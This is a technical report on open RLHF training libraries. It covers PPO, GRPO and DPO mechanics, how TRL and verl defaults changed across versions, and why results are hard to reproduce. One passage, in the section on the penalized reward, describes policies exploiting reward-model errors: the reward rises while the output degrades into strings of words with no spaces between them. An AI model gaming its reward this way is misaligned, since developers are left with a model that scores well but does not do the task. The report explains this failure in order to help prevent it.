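# Open-source RLHF libraries: how default settings shape fine-tuning results, and how hard those results are to reproduce

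## What an RLHF run consists of

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Most readers can say which of two summaries they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. RLHF fits a numerical score to many such choices and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method from a 2017 experiment on Atari games, through work on text summarization, to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and ChatGPT, which made the method famous.

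Few groups now write their own training code. Most install an open library, set the values they care about, and leave the rest at the library's defaults. These defaults affect the result whether or not anyone has looked at them. For example, if nobody sets the clip range, the run uses the library's value. Judging what a default does requires knowing where in the run it acts.

### The three stages

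The standard recipe has three stages. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes an open reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts, and its figures show roughly how large each stage is.

An RLHF run starts with supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained language model only continues text, so developers train it to imitate human-written answers, still by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). All later stages start from the resulting model. Huang and colleagues trained theirs with one pass over 116,722 posts and their summaries.

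In the second stage, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on their choices. The reward model is usually the fine-tuned language model with a new output layer that gives a single number. Its loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If both responses get the same score, the model gives the human's actual choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A lead of one point for the chosen response raises the probability to 0.73 and lowers the loss to 0.31.

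Only differences between scores enter this loss. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, draw the consequence: adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so the comparisons never fix a zero point. A raw score of 2 means nothing by itself, and the raw scores of two separately trained reward models are not comparable. Nor is the score an accurate stand-in for human judgment. After training on 92,858 comparisons, the largest reward model of Huang and colleagues, with 6.9 billion parameters, agreed with the human choice on about 69 percent of held-out pairs, and their 1-billion-parameter model on about 63 percent. (The held-out pairs came from a wider range of summarizers than the training pairs, which makes them a hard test.)

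The third stage is reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring responses more likely. Huang and colleagues generated one million responses in this stage, going through their set of posts between eight and nine times. Most of the settings in this report belong to this stage.

### Four models and a penalized reward

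With PPO (proximal policy optimization, the algorithm used in early RLHF), the third stage involves four networks. The policy is the language model being trained, and it generates the responses. The reward model scores each finished response. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and the code uses its probabilities to measure how far the policy has drifted. The value model predicts, at each token, how much reward remains. Only the policy and the value model change during this stage.

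The quantity to maximize is not the raw score but a penalized reward:

R = r − β·KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a single response, the simplest estimate takes the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's probability for each token, then adds up the results. Libraries offer several estimators, which the section on the penalty covers. The KL coefficient β determines how strongly training penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model.

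The penalty exists because the reward model misjudges some outputs, and enough optimization will find them. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with the 1-billion-parameter model ended with KL values of about 50 and 85. At their β of 0.05, the penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points, but the score rose by more than that, so R still increased. Yet GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred these models' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time, and the text turned out to consist of long strings of words with no spaces between them. A rising reward curve is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved, even when the reward includes the penalty.

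### One PPO iteration, with numbers

In each PPO iteration, the code draws a set of prompts and the policy generates a response to each, sampling one token at a time. The code records the probability of every sampled token. The responses are called rollouts, and together they form the rollout batch. Huang and colleagues used batches of 512, so their million responses took about 1,950 iterations.

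The reward model then scores each response once, at the end token (the special token that closes a response), while the KL penalty applies to every token. In one response that Huang and colleagues logged, the last token has a score of 4.50 and every other token has only a small KL term.

Suppose the prompt is "Can we move lunch to Friday?" and the policy generates "Sounds good", which is three tokens including the end token. The probabilities, score and value estimates below are invented, but the values of β, γ and λ come from Huang and colleagues.

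| | "Sounds" | "good" | end token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Probability under the reference model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Logarithm of policy ÷ reference | 1.099 | 0 | −0.693 |
| KL term, −β × logarithm (β = 0.05) | −0.055 | 0 | +0.035 |
| Reward-model score | | | 1.000 |
| Penalized reward Rₜ | −0.055 | 0 | 1.035 |
| Value estimate Vₜ, before the token | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
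| Prediction error δₜ | 0.745 | −0.600 | 0.435 |
| Advantage Aₜ (γ = 1, λ = 0.95) | 0.567 | −0.187 | 0.435 |

The penalized rewards add up to 0.980, which is the score of 1 minus a total penalty of 0.020. The end token earns a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. The penalty on a single token can therefore be negative, although the true divergence, averaged over everything the policy might write, is never negative.

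Next the code has to decide which tokens deserve credit. The advantage of a token is how much better things went than the value model expected, and its sign says whether to make the token more or less likely. The calculation starts from the one-step prediction error:

δₜ = Rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Before the first token the value model expected 0.40. After "Sounds" it expected 1.20, so that token looks like good news. After "good" the estimate fell to 0.60, so that token looks like bad news. But the response then finished with 1.035, well above 0.60, and the value model had evidently been too gloomy. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) lets such later corrections flow back to earlier tokens:

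Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the advantage of "good" would be −0.600, which comes from the value model's estimates. With λ = 1, it would be −0.165, the reward that followed minus the estimate of 1.20. At λ = 0.95, it is −0.187. Lowering λ makes the advantage depend more on the value model, so errors in that model introduce bias. Raising λ gives more weight to the rewards in this one sample, which increases variance because those rewards depend partly on chance.

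The discount factor γ shrinks rewards that arrive later. Robotics and game playing need it, but in RLHF the score applies to the response as a whole, and Lambert reports that virtually every implementation sets γ to 1. With γ = 0.99, less than 1 percent of the final score would reach the first token of a 500-token response. λ similarly shrinks the weight of later prediction errors, an effect that is easier to overlook. At λ = 0.95, an error 52 tokens later (the distance from first to last token in the 53-token summaries of Huang and colleagues) counts for 7 percent, and one 100 tokens later for 0.6 percent. In long responses, the training signal for early tokens therefore comes mostly from the value model's estimates for them, so a poor value model does more damage.

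Many implementations also rescale the advantages across the batch to mean zero and unit variance, which is called whitening. Whitening can flip the sign of a small advantage, so a response slightly better than expected may still become less likely if the rest of the batch did better.

### The clipped update

The cycle ends with learning. The code splits the rollout batch into mini-batches, takes one optimizer step on each, and may go over the whole batch several times; each pass is an update epoch. The trouble with reusing responses is that after the first step the policy is no longer the model that wrote them. PPO tracks the difference with a probability ratio ρₜ, the token's probability now divided by its probability at generation, and maximizes the average over tokens of

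min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aₜ )

Here clip limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is the clip range. Libraries compute the average differently, which a later section covers.

At the first step every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Suppose ε = 0.2 and, a few steps later, the policy gives "Sounds" a probability of 0.75, "good" 0.45 and the end token 0.30. The ratios are then 1.25, 0.90 and 0.75.

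"Sounds" has a positive advantage, and its ratio has passed 1.2. Its unclipped term is 0.709 and its clipped term is 0.681, so the minimum is the clipped term, which no longer depends on the policy and has zero gradient. "Good" has a negative advantage and a ratio inside the band, so the update keeps lowering its probability. The end token has a positive advantage, but its probability has fallen because updates for other tokens and other responses change the same parameters. Its unclipped term, 0.326, is smaller than its clipped term, 0.348, so the minimum is the unclipped term and the gradient raises the probability again. Clipping removes a token's gradient only when its ratio has already left the band in the direction its advantage favors. It doesn't strictly limit how far a token can move, since updates for other tokens can still push its ratio out of the band.

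Meanwhile the value model trains by squared error towards the advantage plus its old estimate: 0.967, 1.013 and 1.035 for the three tokens.

Huang and colleagues ran four update epochs on each batch, treating the whole batch as one mini-batch, so clipping could affect three of every four steps. Lambert notes that many language-model runs take a single step per batch. If generation and training compute the same probabilities, which is not a safe assumption, the probability ratio in such a run stays at 1 and the clip range in the configuration file has no effect. RLHF code has other cases where one setting silently disables another.

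### Methods that drop parts of the loop

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) removes the value model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group supplies the baseline:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose "Sounds good" scores 1.0 and three other answers to the lunch question score 0.4 each. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantage is 1.5 for the winner and −0.5 for each of the others. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whereas PPO gave "Sounds" and "good" different ones. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores, so scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would give the same advantages. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the scores provide no training signal.

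The rest of the objective is PPO's, except that in the standard form the KL penalty sits in the loss and not in the reward:

objective = average over the group of [ min( ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ ) − β·KL ]

GRPO avoids storing and training a large value network, but it needs more responses per prompt. A similar method, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), subtracts the average score of the *other* responses without dividing the result, which would give 0.6 and −0.2 here.

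The standard deviation of 0.3 comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by three, one less than the group size. Dividing by four is equally defensible and gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58, about 15 percent larger in magnitude. Written descriptions of GRPO seldom specify the divisor.

Another variant replaces the reward model with a short program that checks the answer to, say, a sum or a programming exercise and returns 1 or 0. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. The policy, rollouts, advantages and clipped update stay the same, so experiments with verifiable rewards can still inform RLHF. But checking whether a response ends in 77 involves no learned model whose errors the policy could exploit, and Lambert observes that many such runs switch off the KL penalty. A result about batch size or numerical precision may well carry over from one setting to the other, but the finding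 that a run does well with β = 0 is unlikely to, because with a learned reward the penalty helps keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors.

DPO (direct preference optimization) avoids the loop altogether. The derivation begins from the same penalized reward. For a given β, the policy that maximizes R has an exact form: each response's probability is proportional to

reference probability × exp(r/β)

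At β = 0.05, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another gains a factor of e², about 7.4, in relative probability. Solving this expression for r gives

r = β·log( policy probability / reference probability ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Substituting that into the reward-model loss makes the last term cancel, because the chosen and the rejected response share a prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

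loss = −log σ( β·[ log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected ] )

where each log-ratio compares the policy with the reference model. Training then needs only the stored comparisons and two models, with nothing to generate or score along the way. β survives, as do the learning rate and the batch size, but γ, λ, ε and the sampling settings all vanish.

The algebra behind DPO holds at the optimum, which real training may not reach. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models and reward models on the same comparisons in the same order. When used as a reward model, the DPO policy predicted held-out human choices less accurately than the trained reward model did, at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds. Lambert judges from several comparisons that DPO is "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, but still advises most practitioners to start with it because it is much simpler to run.

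### The open libraries

This report refers throughout to five libraries. TRL, from Hugging Face, is designed to cover many methods and be easy to start using. It runs on a single GPU, and *TRL v1.0* (2026), also from Hugging Face, counts more than 75 training methods in it. OpenRLHF spreads a run over many machines with Ray, a system for distributing work, and generates text with vLLM, a fast inference engine. verl is built for still larger runs and has been tested on a model with 671 billion parameters. It needs the most infrastructure of these three libraries according to a comparison by Hugging Face, which maintains one of them. NVIDIA develops NeMo-RL for training that has to grow from one GPU to large clusters. The Allen Institute for AI uses open-instruct to train the models it publishes, including the Tülu series, so the library's scripts also record what the institute's researchers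 ran. Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular fine-tuning tools, build directly on TRL, and Hugging Face acknowledges that a changed default in TRL reaches their users at once. Hugging Face now promises stable interfaces in TRL for supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling, DPO, RLOO and GRPO, but not for PPO.

### Reruns, reproductions and settings

A rerun repeats the same code with the same settings, changing at most the random seed, and reruns measure how much the result varies by chance. A reproduction is an attempt to get the reported result with code or settings that may differ, which tests whether the result depends on unreported details.

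Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's work using the open Pythia models instead of OpenAI's own. They used one learning rate for all three stages, whereas OpenAI had searched for a separate one for each. As in the original, larger models won more often against human-written summaries, and their best model won nearly 80 percent of the time. They also repeated their own runs with four seeds for each model size, and the two 1-billion-parameter runs that collapsed used the same recipe as the others of that size.

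An RLHF run has more settings than its named hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, β, ε and λ. These have entries in a configuration file, and papers usually list them in a table.

Others are unnamed choices in the code. Huang and colleagues single out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If it stays on, the same token gets a different probability each time the code computes it, so the ratios do not start at 1 and the KL estimate becomes unreliable, but the run does not crash. Other such choices are whitening and how the code handles a response that never reaches its end token. Huang and colleagues had to guess at some of these choices. They inferred that the original code had reshuffled and reused posts, because OpenAI reported a million training responses but had only 116,722 posts. OpenAI's paper and its released code also differed on the initial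 weights of the reward model's output layer, and Huang and colleagues followed the code.

Software versions are also settings, because an upgrade can change a default without anyone editing the configuration. An upgrade can also change the arithmetic. Lambert explains that the engine that generates text and the framework that trains the model may assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights, because they use different low-level routines and numerical precision. A configuration file that doesn't record the versions of both the engine and the framework leaves part of the run unspecified.

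## Where default values come from and how libraries differ

TRL's default learning rate for PPO has changed several times. It was 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ in version 0.11.4, 5 × 10⁻⁵ in September 2025, and 3 × 10⁻⁶ by July 2026, about a seventeenth of the value ten months earlier. Because the learning rate scales every update to the policy, people who report using the default may have run quite different experiments.

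### Finding the value a run uses

TRL builds on Transformers, Hugging Face's general library for language models, and reuses its configuration class, `TrainingArguments`. That class covers any kind of training and has a default learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. TRL's class for PPO, `PPOConfig`, inherits these settings and adds the ones that only PPO needs. The July 2026 edition of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lists four inherited defaults that `PPOConfig` replaces. It lowers the learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁶, turns on 16-bit arithmetic and a memory-saving technique, and makes logging more frequent. The other inherited defaults are unchanged, including a learning rate that falls linearly during the run and a limit of 1.0 on the size of the gradient.

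The odd value of September 2025 came from this inheritance. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* from that month, when version 0.23 was current, shows `PPOConfig` with its parent's learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, so PPO users who didn't set their own got a general-purpose default. The benchmark command on the same page, however, used 3 × 10⁻⁶.

Such commands and published recipes are another source of settings, but they affect only the users who copy them. Hugging Face ran this command to check its PPO code on a model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's summaries to the reference summaries 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent for the model before reinforcement learning. Besides the learning rate, the command set a larger batch, a total of one million responses, a stop token, and a penalty for responses that never reach their end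 token, none of which was a default. The 64.7 percent is therefore good evidence for the command but little evidence for a run with default settings. The default learning rate has since changed to match the command, but the other values still differ.

Values set on the command line are applied last and override the others, provided the script uses the parser that turns the configuration class into command-line options. A script that creates the configuration object itself uses the values its author wrote in the code.

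Some values aren't set in any layer because the code computes them when the run starts. TRL's PPO batch size is the number of responses per GPU, times the number of GPUs, times the number of gradient accumulation steps (how many small batches the code processes before each optimizer step). The benchmark command sets 16 responses per GPU and 4 accumulation steps, so the batch size is 64 on one GPU and 512 on eight GPUs, which is the size Huang and colleagues used.

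Other fields are empty by default and take their value from another field. In TRL's GRPO configuration, an empty upper clip range takes the value of the lower one, ε, so a user who increases ε widens the range on both sides. The configuration also has a field for extra generation options, which override the named settings. A configuration file can therefore list a temperature of 1.0 while the run samples at 0.7, because the extra options set it to 0.7.

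A few defaults take effect only when the user changes another setting. TRL's GRPO trainer, for example, has a correction for differences between generation and training probabilities that is on by default but has no effect unless the user switches generation to vLLM, so a user who turns on vLLM for speed also changes the loss.

Reading the configuration class therefore isn't enough. It is safer to print the configuration object after the code has created the trainer, and to save the output with the number of GPUs and the software versions. TRL's `trl env` command lists versions. The sample output in Hugging Face's release notes for version 0.12.0 includes PyTorch, Transformers, DeepSpeed and the exact TRL commit. It doesn't include vLLM, so anyone who generates text with vLLM on a release of that age has to record the vLLM version separately.

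### Default values by version

The table lists the default values. The oldest column comes from Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation for version 0.11.4, and the GRPO column comes from Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* of June 2026.

| Setting | TRL PPO, 0.11.4 | TRL PPO, September 2025 (0.23) | TRL PPO, July 2026 | TRL GRPO, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
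| Rollout batch, responses per GPU | 128 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mini-batches per rollout batch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Update epochs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| KL coefficient β | adaptive, starts at 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Where the KL penalty goes | reward | reward | reward | loss, if β is above 0 |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loss aggregation | no option | no option | no option | token-level ("dapo") |
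| Longest response, in tokens | user's code decides | 53 | 53 | 256 |
| Sampling temperature | user's code decides | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The clip range ε is 0.2 in every column, but it affects training only in the PPO columns. By default, GRPO takes one optimizer step per batch, so ε has no effect apart from numerical differences. A user who varies ε but keeps the other defaults might wrongly conclude that GRPO is insensitive to it in general.

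GRPO generates eight responses per prompt by default, and the default batch size is also eight responses per GPU, so each optimizer step on a single GPU uses only one prompt. With a 0-or-1 reward, a policy that solves a given problem 90 percent of the time will get all eight responses right 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). When that happens, the scores provide no training signal. A reward model rarely gives exact ties, but one prompt is still a very noisy basis for an update. These defaults let a first run fit into memory, but I would not read them as a recommendation for a serious run.

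For RLHF, the most important entry is the zero in the β row. TRL's GRPO trainer accepts either a learned reward model or an answer-checking function, and β defaults to 0 for both, so a user who supplies a reward model and changes no other setting optimizes against it with no KL penalty. The main attraction of this default is lower resource use, because TRL doesn't load the reference model when β is 0; the section on the penalty covers the reasons in full. DeepSeek-R1, the best-known model trained with GRPO, used a β of 0.001, according to the same documentation.

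A default can be closely tied to one experiment. The response limit of 53 tokens, about 40 English words, is the length of the Reddit summaries in Huang and colleagues' work. For a chat assistant, it would cut off most answers mid-sentence, and the reward model would score the fragments.

verl 0.4.1 starts from a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, one update epoch, a clip range of 0.2 and no KL loss, the same four values as TRL's GRPO trainer. The libraries differ more in how they organize and name their settings. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, compared the code of seven training frameworks and had to map every option name by hand. For example, raising only the upper side of the clip range means setting `clip_ratio_high` in verl, `epsilon_high` in TRL and `eps_clip_low_high` in OpenRLHF. verl registers its loss functions by name, whereas TRL has a loss-type field. AReaL, a framework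 built for asynchronous training, ships one example configuration per algorithm, so the line between an example and a default is thin there. Copying a configuration from one library to another means translating each entry, and an entry that the translator misses falls back to the new library's default.

### How TRL's PPO defaults changed

An early edition of Hugging Face's *Trainer* describes TRL's first PPO implementation as largely following the structure of "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences", the 2019 OpenAI paper by Ziegler and colleagues. The learning rate was then 1 × 10⁻⁵. The KL coefficient started at 0.2, and the code adjusted it during training to keep the divergence near a target of 6. By version 0.11.4 the learning rate had risen to 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, and the documentation credited OpenAI's 2020 summarization work as the main inspiration. These credits concern the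 code's design and don't establish where each number came from.

Version 0.12.0 removed this trainer and gave its name, `PPOTrainer`, to a second implementation previously called PPOv2. The new trainer follows Huang and colleagues, and several of its defaults match their experiment: a β of 0.05, four update epochs over the whole batch at once, and the 53 tokens.

An old script can't run unchanged on the new trainer. Previously, the user wrote a training loop that generated responses, scored them, and passed the responses and scores to the trainer. The new trainer takes the reward model as an argument and runs the loop itself. This change is obvious, but users can easily miss what happens to the settings once they have rewritten the script.

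If the user rewrites the script for version 0.23, sets only what the code requires, and trains on one GPU, the learning rate is 3.5 times higher and each batch has 8 responses instead of 128. β drops from an adaptive 0.2 to a fixed 0.05, so a response with a KL of 10 loses 0.5 points instead of the initial 2. A separate value model replaces the small output layer on top of the policy. The old trainer skipped mini-batches with an extremely high average probability ratio. The new configuration does not, though it does limit the size of the gradient. The higher learning rate, noisier batches and weaker penalty all make it easier for the policy to move far from its starting point.

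γ, λ, ε, the number of update epochs and the value loss weight are the same in both runs, so the runs would look identical in a paper's table that listed only these settings.

The next change, made between September 2025 and July 2026, lowered the default learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶. This sensible correction brought the default into line with the command that Hugging Face had tested. But a user who had relied on the old default, perhaps adjusting β and the batch size until training was stable, would find after upgrading that training barely changed the policy. TRL logs the learning rate as `lr`, so the user could find the cause by comparing the first logged values from runs before and after the upgrade.

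### Stable and experimental code

In version 1.0, released on March 31, 2026, Hugging Face divided TRL into a stable part and an experimental part. The stable part follows semantic versioning, which allows changes that break existing code only when the first version number increases, as in 2.0. Anything in the experimental part "may change or be removed in any release without notice", according to Hugging Face's *TRL* package page.

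Hugging Face moved PPO to the experimental part of TRL, as `trl.experimental.ppo`, before version 1.0, according to its *Releases* page, and the July 2026 documentation still lists it there. This is awkward for the algorithm used in early RLHF and for anyone who wants to build on earlier PPO results. The move doesn't mean that Hugging Face found the code faulty, since promotion to the stable part depends on how much a method is used relative to the work of maintaining it. Hugging Face also tries to reduce the code differences between methods before promoting one. DPO and GRPO have evidently been used more than PPO.

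TRL's package page lists 12 minor versions after 1.0.0, up to 1.12.0, and any of them could have changed a PPO default. Someone running PPO should therefore pin an exact version in the installation file, such as 1.11.0, rather than "1.0 or later".

The move to TRL 1.0 itself changed few defaults in the stable trainers. Hugging Face's *Migrating from TRL v0 to v1* lists one changed default, which applies to both GRPO and RLOO. vLLM now runs inside the training process and shares its GPUs, instead of running as a separate server. This affects memory and speed more than the resulting model.

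Later releases may have changed a default in a stable trainer. In the June 2026 documentation, GRPO's `use_bias_correction_kl` setting is off by default. Pan, working from a mid-October 2026 snapshot of the TRL code, describes TRL as applying a KL correction from the DeepSeek-V3.2 report whenever β is above zero. If the two are the same correction, which seems likely, the default changed within a few months, and users with a non-zero β began training with a different penalty term. I'd pin the version for stable trainers too.

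### Several algorithms under one name

"We trained with GRPO in TRL" leaves many training settings unspecified, even when the version is known. TRL's GRPO configuration class offers at least five loss functions, including the original GRPO loss and the default, "dapo". Another field sets whether each token gets its own probability ratio or the whole response shares one. Other fields control how advantages are scaled and whether responses that hit the length limit are excluded. Several of these choices produce different gradients from the same rollouts, so they amount to different algorithms.

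The default clip range in Hugging Face's TRL stays at 0.2 when a user chooses GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), which computes one ratio per response by averaging the log-ratios of its tokens. The *TRL documentation* gives a recipe for reproducing the GSPO paper's setup, with clip ranges of 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above. The default is 500 times wider than the larger of these.

Averaging explains the difference in scale. Suppose one token in a 100-token response becomes 25 percent more likely and the others stay the same. The token's own ratio is 1.25, which is above the usual limit of 1.2. The response's ratio is only 1.0022, which is well above GSPO's limit of 1.0004 but far below 1.2. A user who selects ratios for whole responses and leaves ε unchanged has therefore turned clipping off for most purposes, and will not see an error message.

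The recipe also sets β to 0. Its comments cite a section of the paper for the clip ranges, but for β they cite a comment on a code change in verl. Whoever wrote the TRL recipe had to consult a discussion in another library to learn one of the published method's settings.

The meaning of "default GRPO" has also changed over time. Pan dates TRL's switch to token-level loss aggregation, which averages over all the tokens in a batch, to August 2025. Baselines run before and after that month may both be correctly described as GRPO with default settings, yet weight long and short responses differently. A useful report includes the library, its version, the loss type, the level at which the ratio is computed, and the advantage scaling.

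### Which new methods reach the libraries

Researchers constantly publish changes to these algorithms. In a technical report from October 2026, Pan measured how often libraries adopt such changes as defaults. From 139,135 computer-science papers posted between January 2025 and June 2026, he selected the 6,939 that mention both language models and reinforcement learning. Of these, 1,598 proposed a training method for general use, judging by their titles and abstracts. A manual check of 200 papers matched this labeling in 188 cases. He then tracked the option names in seven frameworks, including TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and NeMo-RL, through every commit on their main branches, and searched the code for citations of the papers.

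Only 37 of the 1,598 methods (2.3 percent) had reached any of the seven frameworks, even counting experimental code and example recipes. Papers from 2026 had less time to be noticed, but even for 2025 the figure is 31 of 769. Only one method, token-level loss aggregation in TRL, became an unconditional default, active in every run with unchanged settings. A few more are conditional defaults, such as TRL's correction for vLLM. Default settings thus consist almost entirely of older choices, and a user who wants a recent method nearly always has to switch it on or write it.

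Which methods get in? Pan compared the 31 included methods from 2025 with 150 others from the same year.

| Trait of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model of 30 billion parameters or more | 41% | 10% |
| Changed a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing loss | 29% | 9% |
| Motivated by a named training failure | 84% | 70% |
| Released training code | 44% | 44% |

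The first two gaps remain after excluding papers from the companies that maintain the frameworks, although the numbers are small (6 of 19 against 9 of 119 for model size). Released code made no difference, which surprised me. Maintainers may prefer changes that fit into one configuration field and address problems seen in large runs. But the comparison is observational, and well-funded teams, which train larger models, may also have better contacts among maintainers.

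A method's inclusion in a library is weak evidence that it improves training. Half of the included methods were added within about 30 days of the paper, and TRL added GSPO three days after its paper, which left little time for anyone to repeat the experiments. Of the 88 merged code changes that added recent methods to the frameworks, 26 had training results in the public discussion. Maintainers may have run tests they never posted, and NeMo-RL reviewers asked for results in 8 of their 13 cases. Inclusion does show that a method fits the code and that somebody wanted it there.

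A method's absence from the frameworks also doesn't show that maintainers rejected it. Maintainers publicly declined or redirected proposals for only 12 of the 1,561 methods that no framework included. For 96 percent of the 1,561, Pan found no discussion in any of the frameworks that cited the paper.

In one of Pan's cases, behavior changed without any option changing. In June 2025 a NeMo-RL developer wrote a correction to the gradient of the KL penalty, put it behind a switch, and withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later a bug fix made the corrected gradient standard for every run with a KL penalty. Configuration files from before and after that fix would show no difference, because the switch no longer existed.

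If defaults caused many failures, users might report them. Pan searched the 7,075 issues and discussions opened in the seven frameworks since January 2025 for signs of 13 known kinds of training failure, and read the 648 that matched. Only 48 reported a failure the writer had seen in a run. Of these, 23 described a collapse, such as a reward that fell to zero, without naming a cause, 12 named a mismatch between generation and training probabilities, and three mentioned a growing KL penalty.

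The count of 48 failure reports is a lower bound. Pan also read 250 of the threads that his search had not matched and found no failure reports, but zero in 250 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2 percent, so the 6,427 unmatched threads could contain up to about 77 more. Most failures probably never become a public thread. A user whose run collapses is likely to lower the learning rate and start again, and one whose run is only worse than it could have been has nothing to report. So a default can't be assumed safe just because few people complain about it.

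Pan states that "inclusion is not use". His data cover what code the frameworks contain, not how many people run it or what results they get. Hugging Face's comparison from March 2026 lists 3 million monthly downloads from Python's public package index for TRL, about 100,000 for verl and 3,600 for OpenRLHF. These counts don't reliably measure use either, because automated systems constantly reinstall packages and some groups install straight from the source code. How many RLHF runs leave a given setting at its default is still unknown.

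## Setting the learning rate, optimizer and batch sizes

RLHF runs that train all of a model's weights typically use learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, which is low even for fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) tested a range of learning rates on nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that training all the weights worked best near 3 × 10⁻⁵.

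### Why the rates are so small

Nearly every run uses the Adam optimizer or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by roughly

learning rate × m / √v

The scale of the gradient cancels in this ratio, so a weight with a tiny but constant gradient moves by the full learning rate at every step. If the gradient is pure noise, its positive and negative values only partly cancel in m, and with the usual averaging the weight still moves by about 23 percent of the learning rate in a typical step.

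Policy gradients are very noisy. Supervised fine-tuning has a target for every token, while reinforcement learning usually has one score for a whole response. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that each response provides roughly one bit of information. When responses run to thousands of tokens, each token provides about a thousand times less information than in supervised training. A high learning rate therefore adds a lot of random movement to the weights and little progress. The policy also generates its own training data, so a step that is too large degrades the next batch of rollouts as well.

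These arguments support low learning rates but don't give a specific number, so the usual range comes from practice. verl's defaults are 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning and 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning, and *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept both in its experiments. But most of the summarization models of Huang and colleagues trained well at 3 × 10⁻⁶ in all three stages, so the last stage doesn't always need a lower rate than the first.

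The learning rate schedule also matters. Huang and colleagues let the rate fall linearly to zero, while Zhou and colleagues held it constant. Under a linear schedule, the rate at any point depends on the planned length of the run. After 500,000 responses, a run planned for a million still has a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, while a run planned for 500,000 has reached zero. In supervised runs by O'Neill and colleagues, a constant rate helped only when the chosen rate was too low. At the best rate, a decaying schedule gave a lower loss in all six comparisons.

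With rates this low, weight updates can also be lost to rounding. In the 16-bit format bf16, consecutive numbers near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so adding 3 × 10⁻⁶ to a weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged. Mixed-precision training avoids this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights for the optimizer. A script that stores and updates the weights only in bf16 can log a normal learning rate while many weights never change.

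### Signs of a bad rate in the logs

Trainers often log two quantities called KL. One compares the policy with the reference model, so it reflects the whole run so far. The other, logged as `policy/approxkl` by Huang and colleagues, compares the policy with the version that generated the current rollouts, so it measures only the latest optimizer steps. Their logged values match half the mean squared change in the tokens' log-probabilities, so a value of 0.0004 means a typical token's probability changed by about 3 percent.

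The clip fraction is the share of tokens whose probability ratio lies outside the clip range. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. The table gives rules of thumb for reading these logs.

| Logged quantity | Rate too low | Rate too high |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference model | Stays near zero for hundreds of steps | Climbs steeply or spikes |
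| Approximate KL and clip fraction | Near zero even in the last update epoch | High from the first batches |
| Reward | Flat or rising very slowly | Jumps and then falls, or rises while the text gets worse |
| Entropy | Hardly changes | Drops quickly as the policy repeats itself, or shoots up as the text turns random |

Other settings can produce the same patterns. For example, a large KL coefficient β also keeps the policy near the reference model. If the approximate KL is normal but the KL from the reference model stays flat, the KL penalty is the more likely cause. If both are near zero, the optimizer is barely changing the policy.

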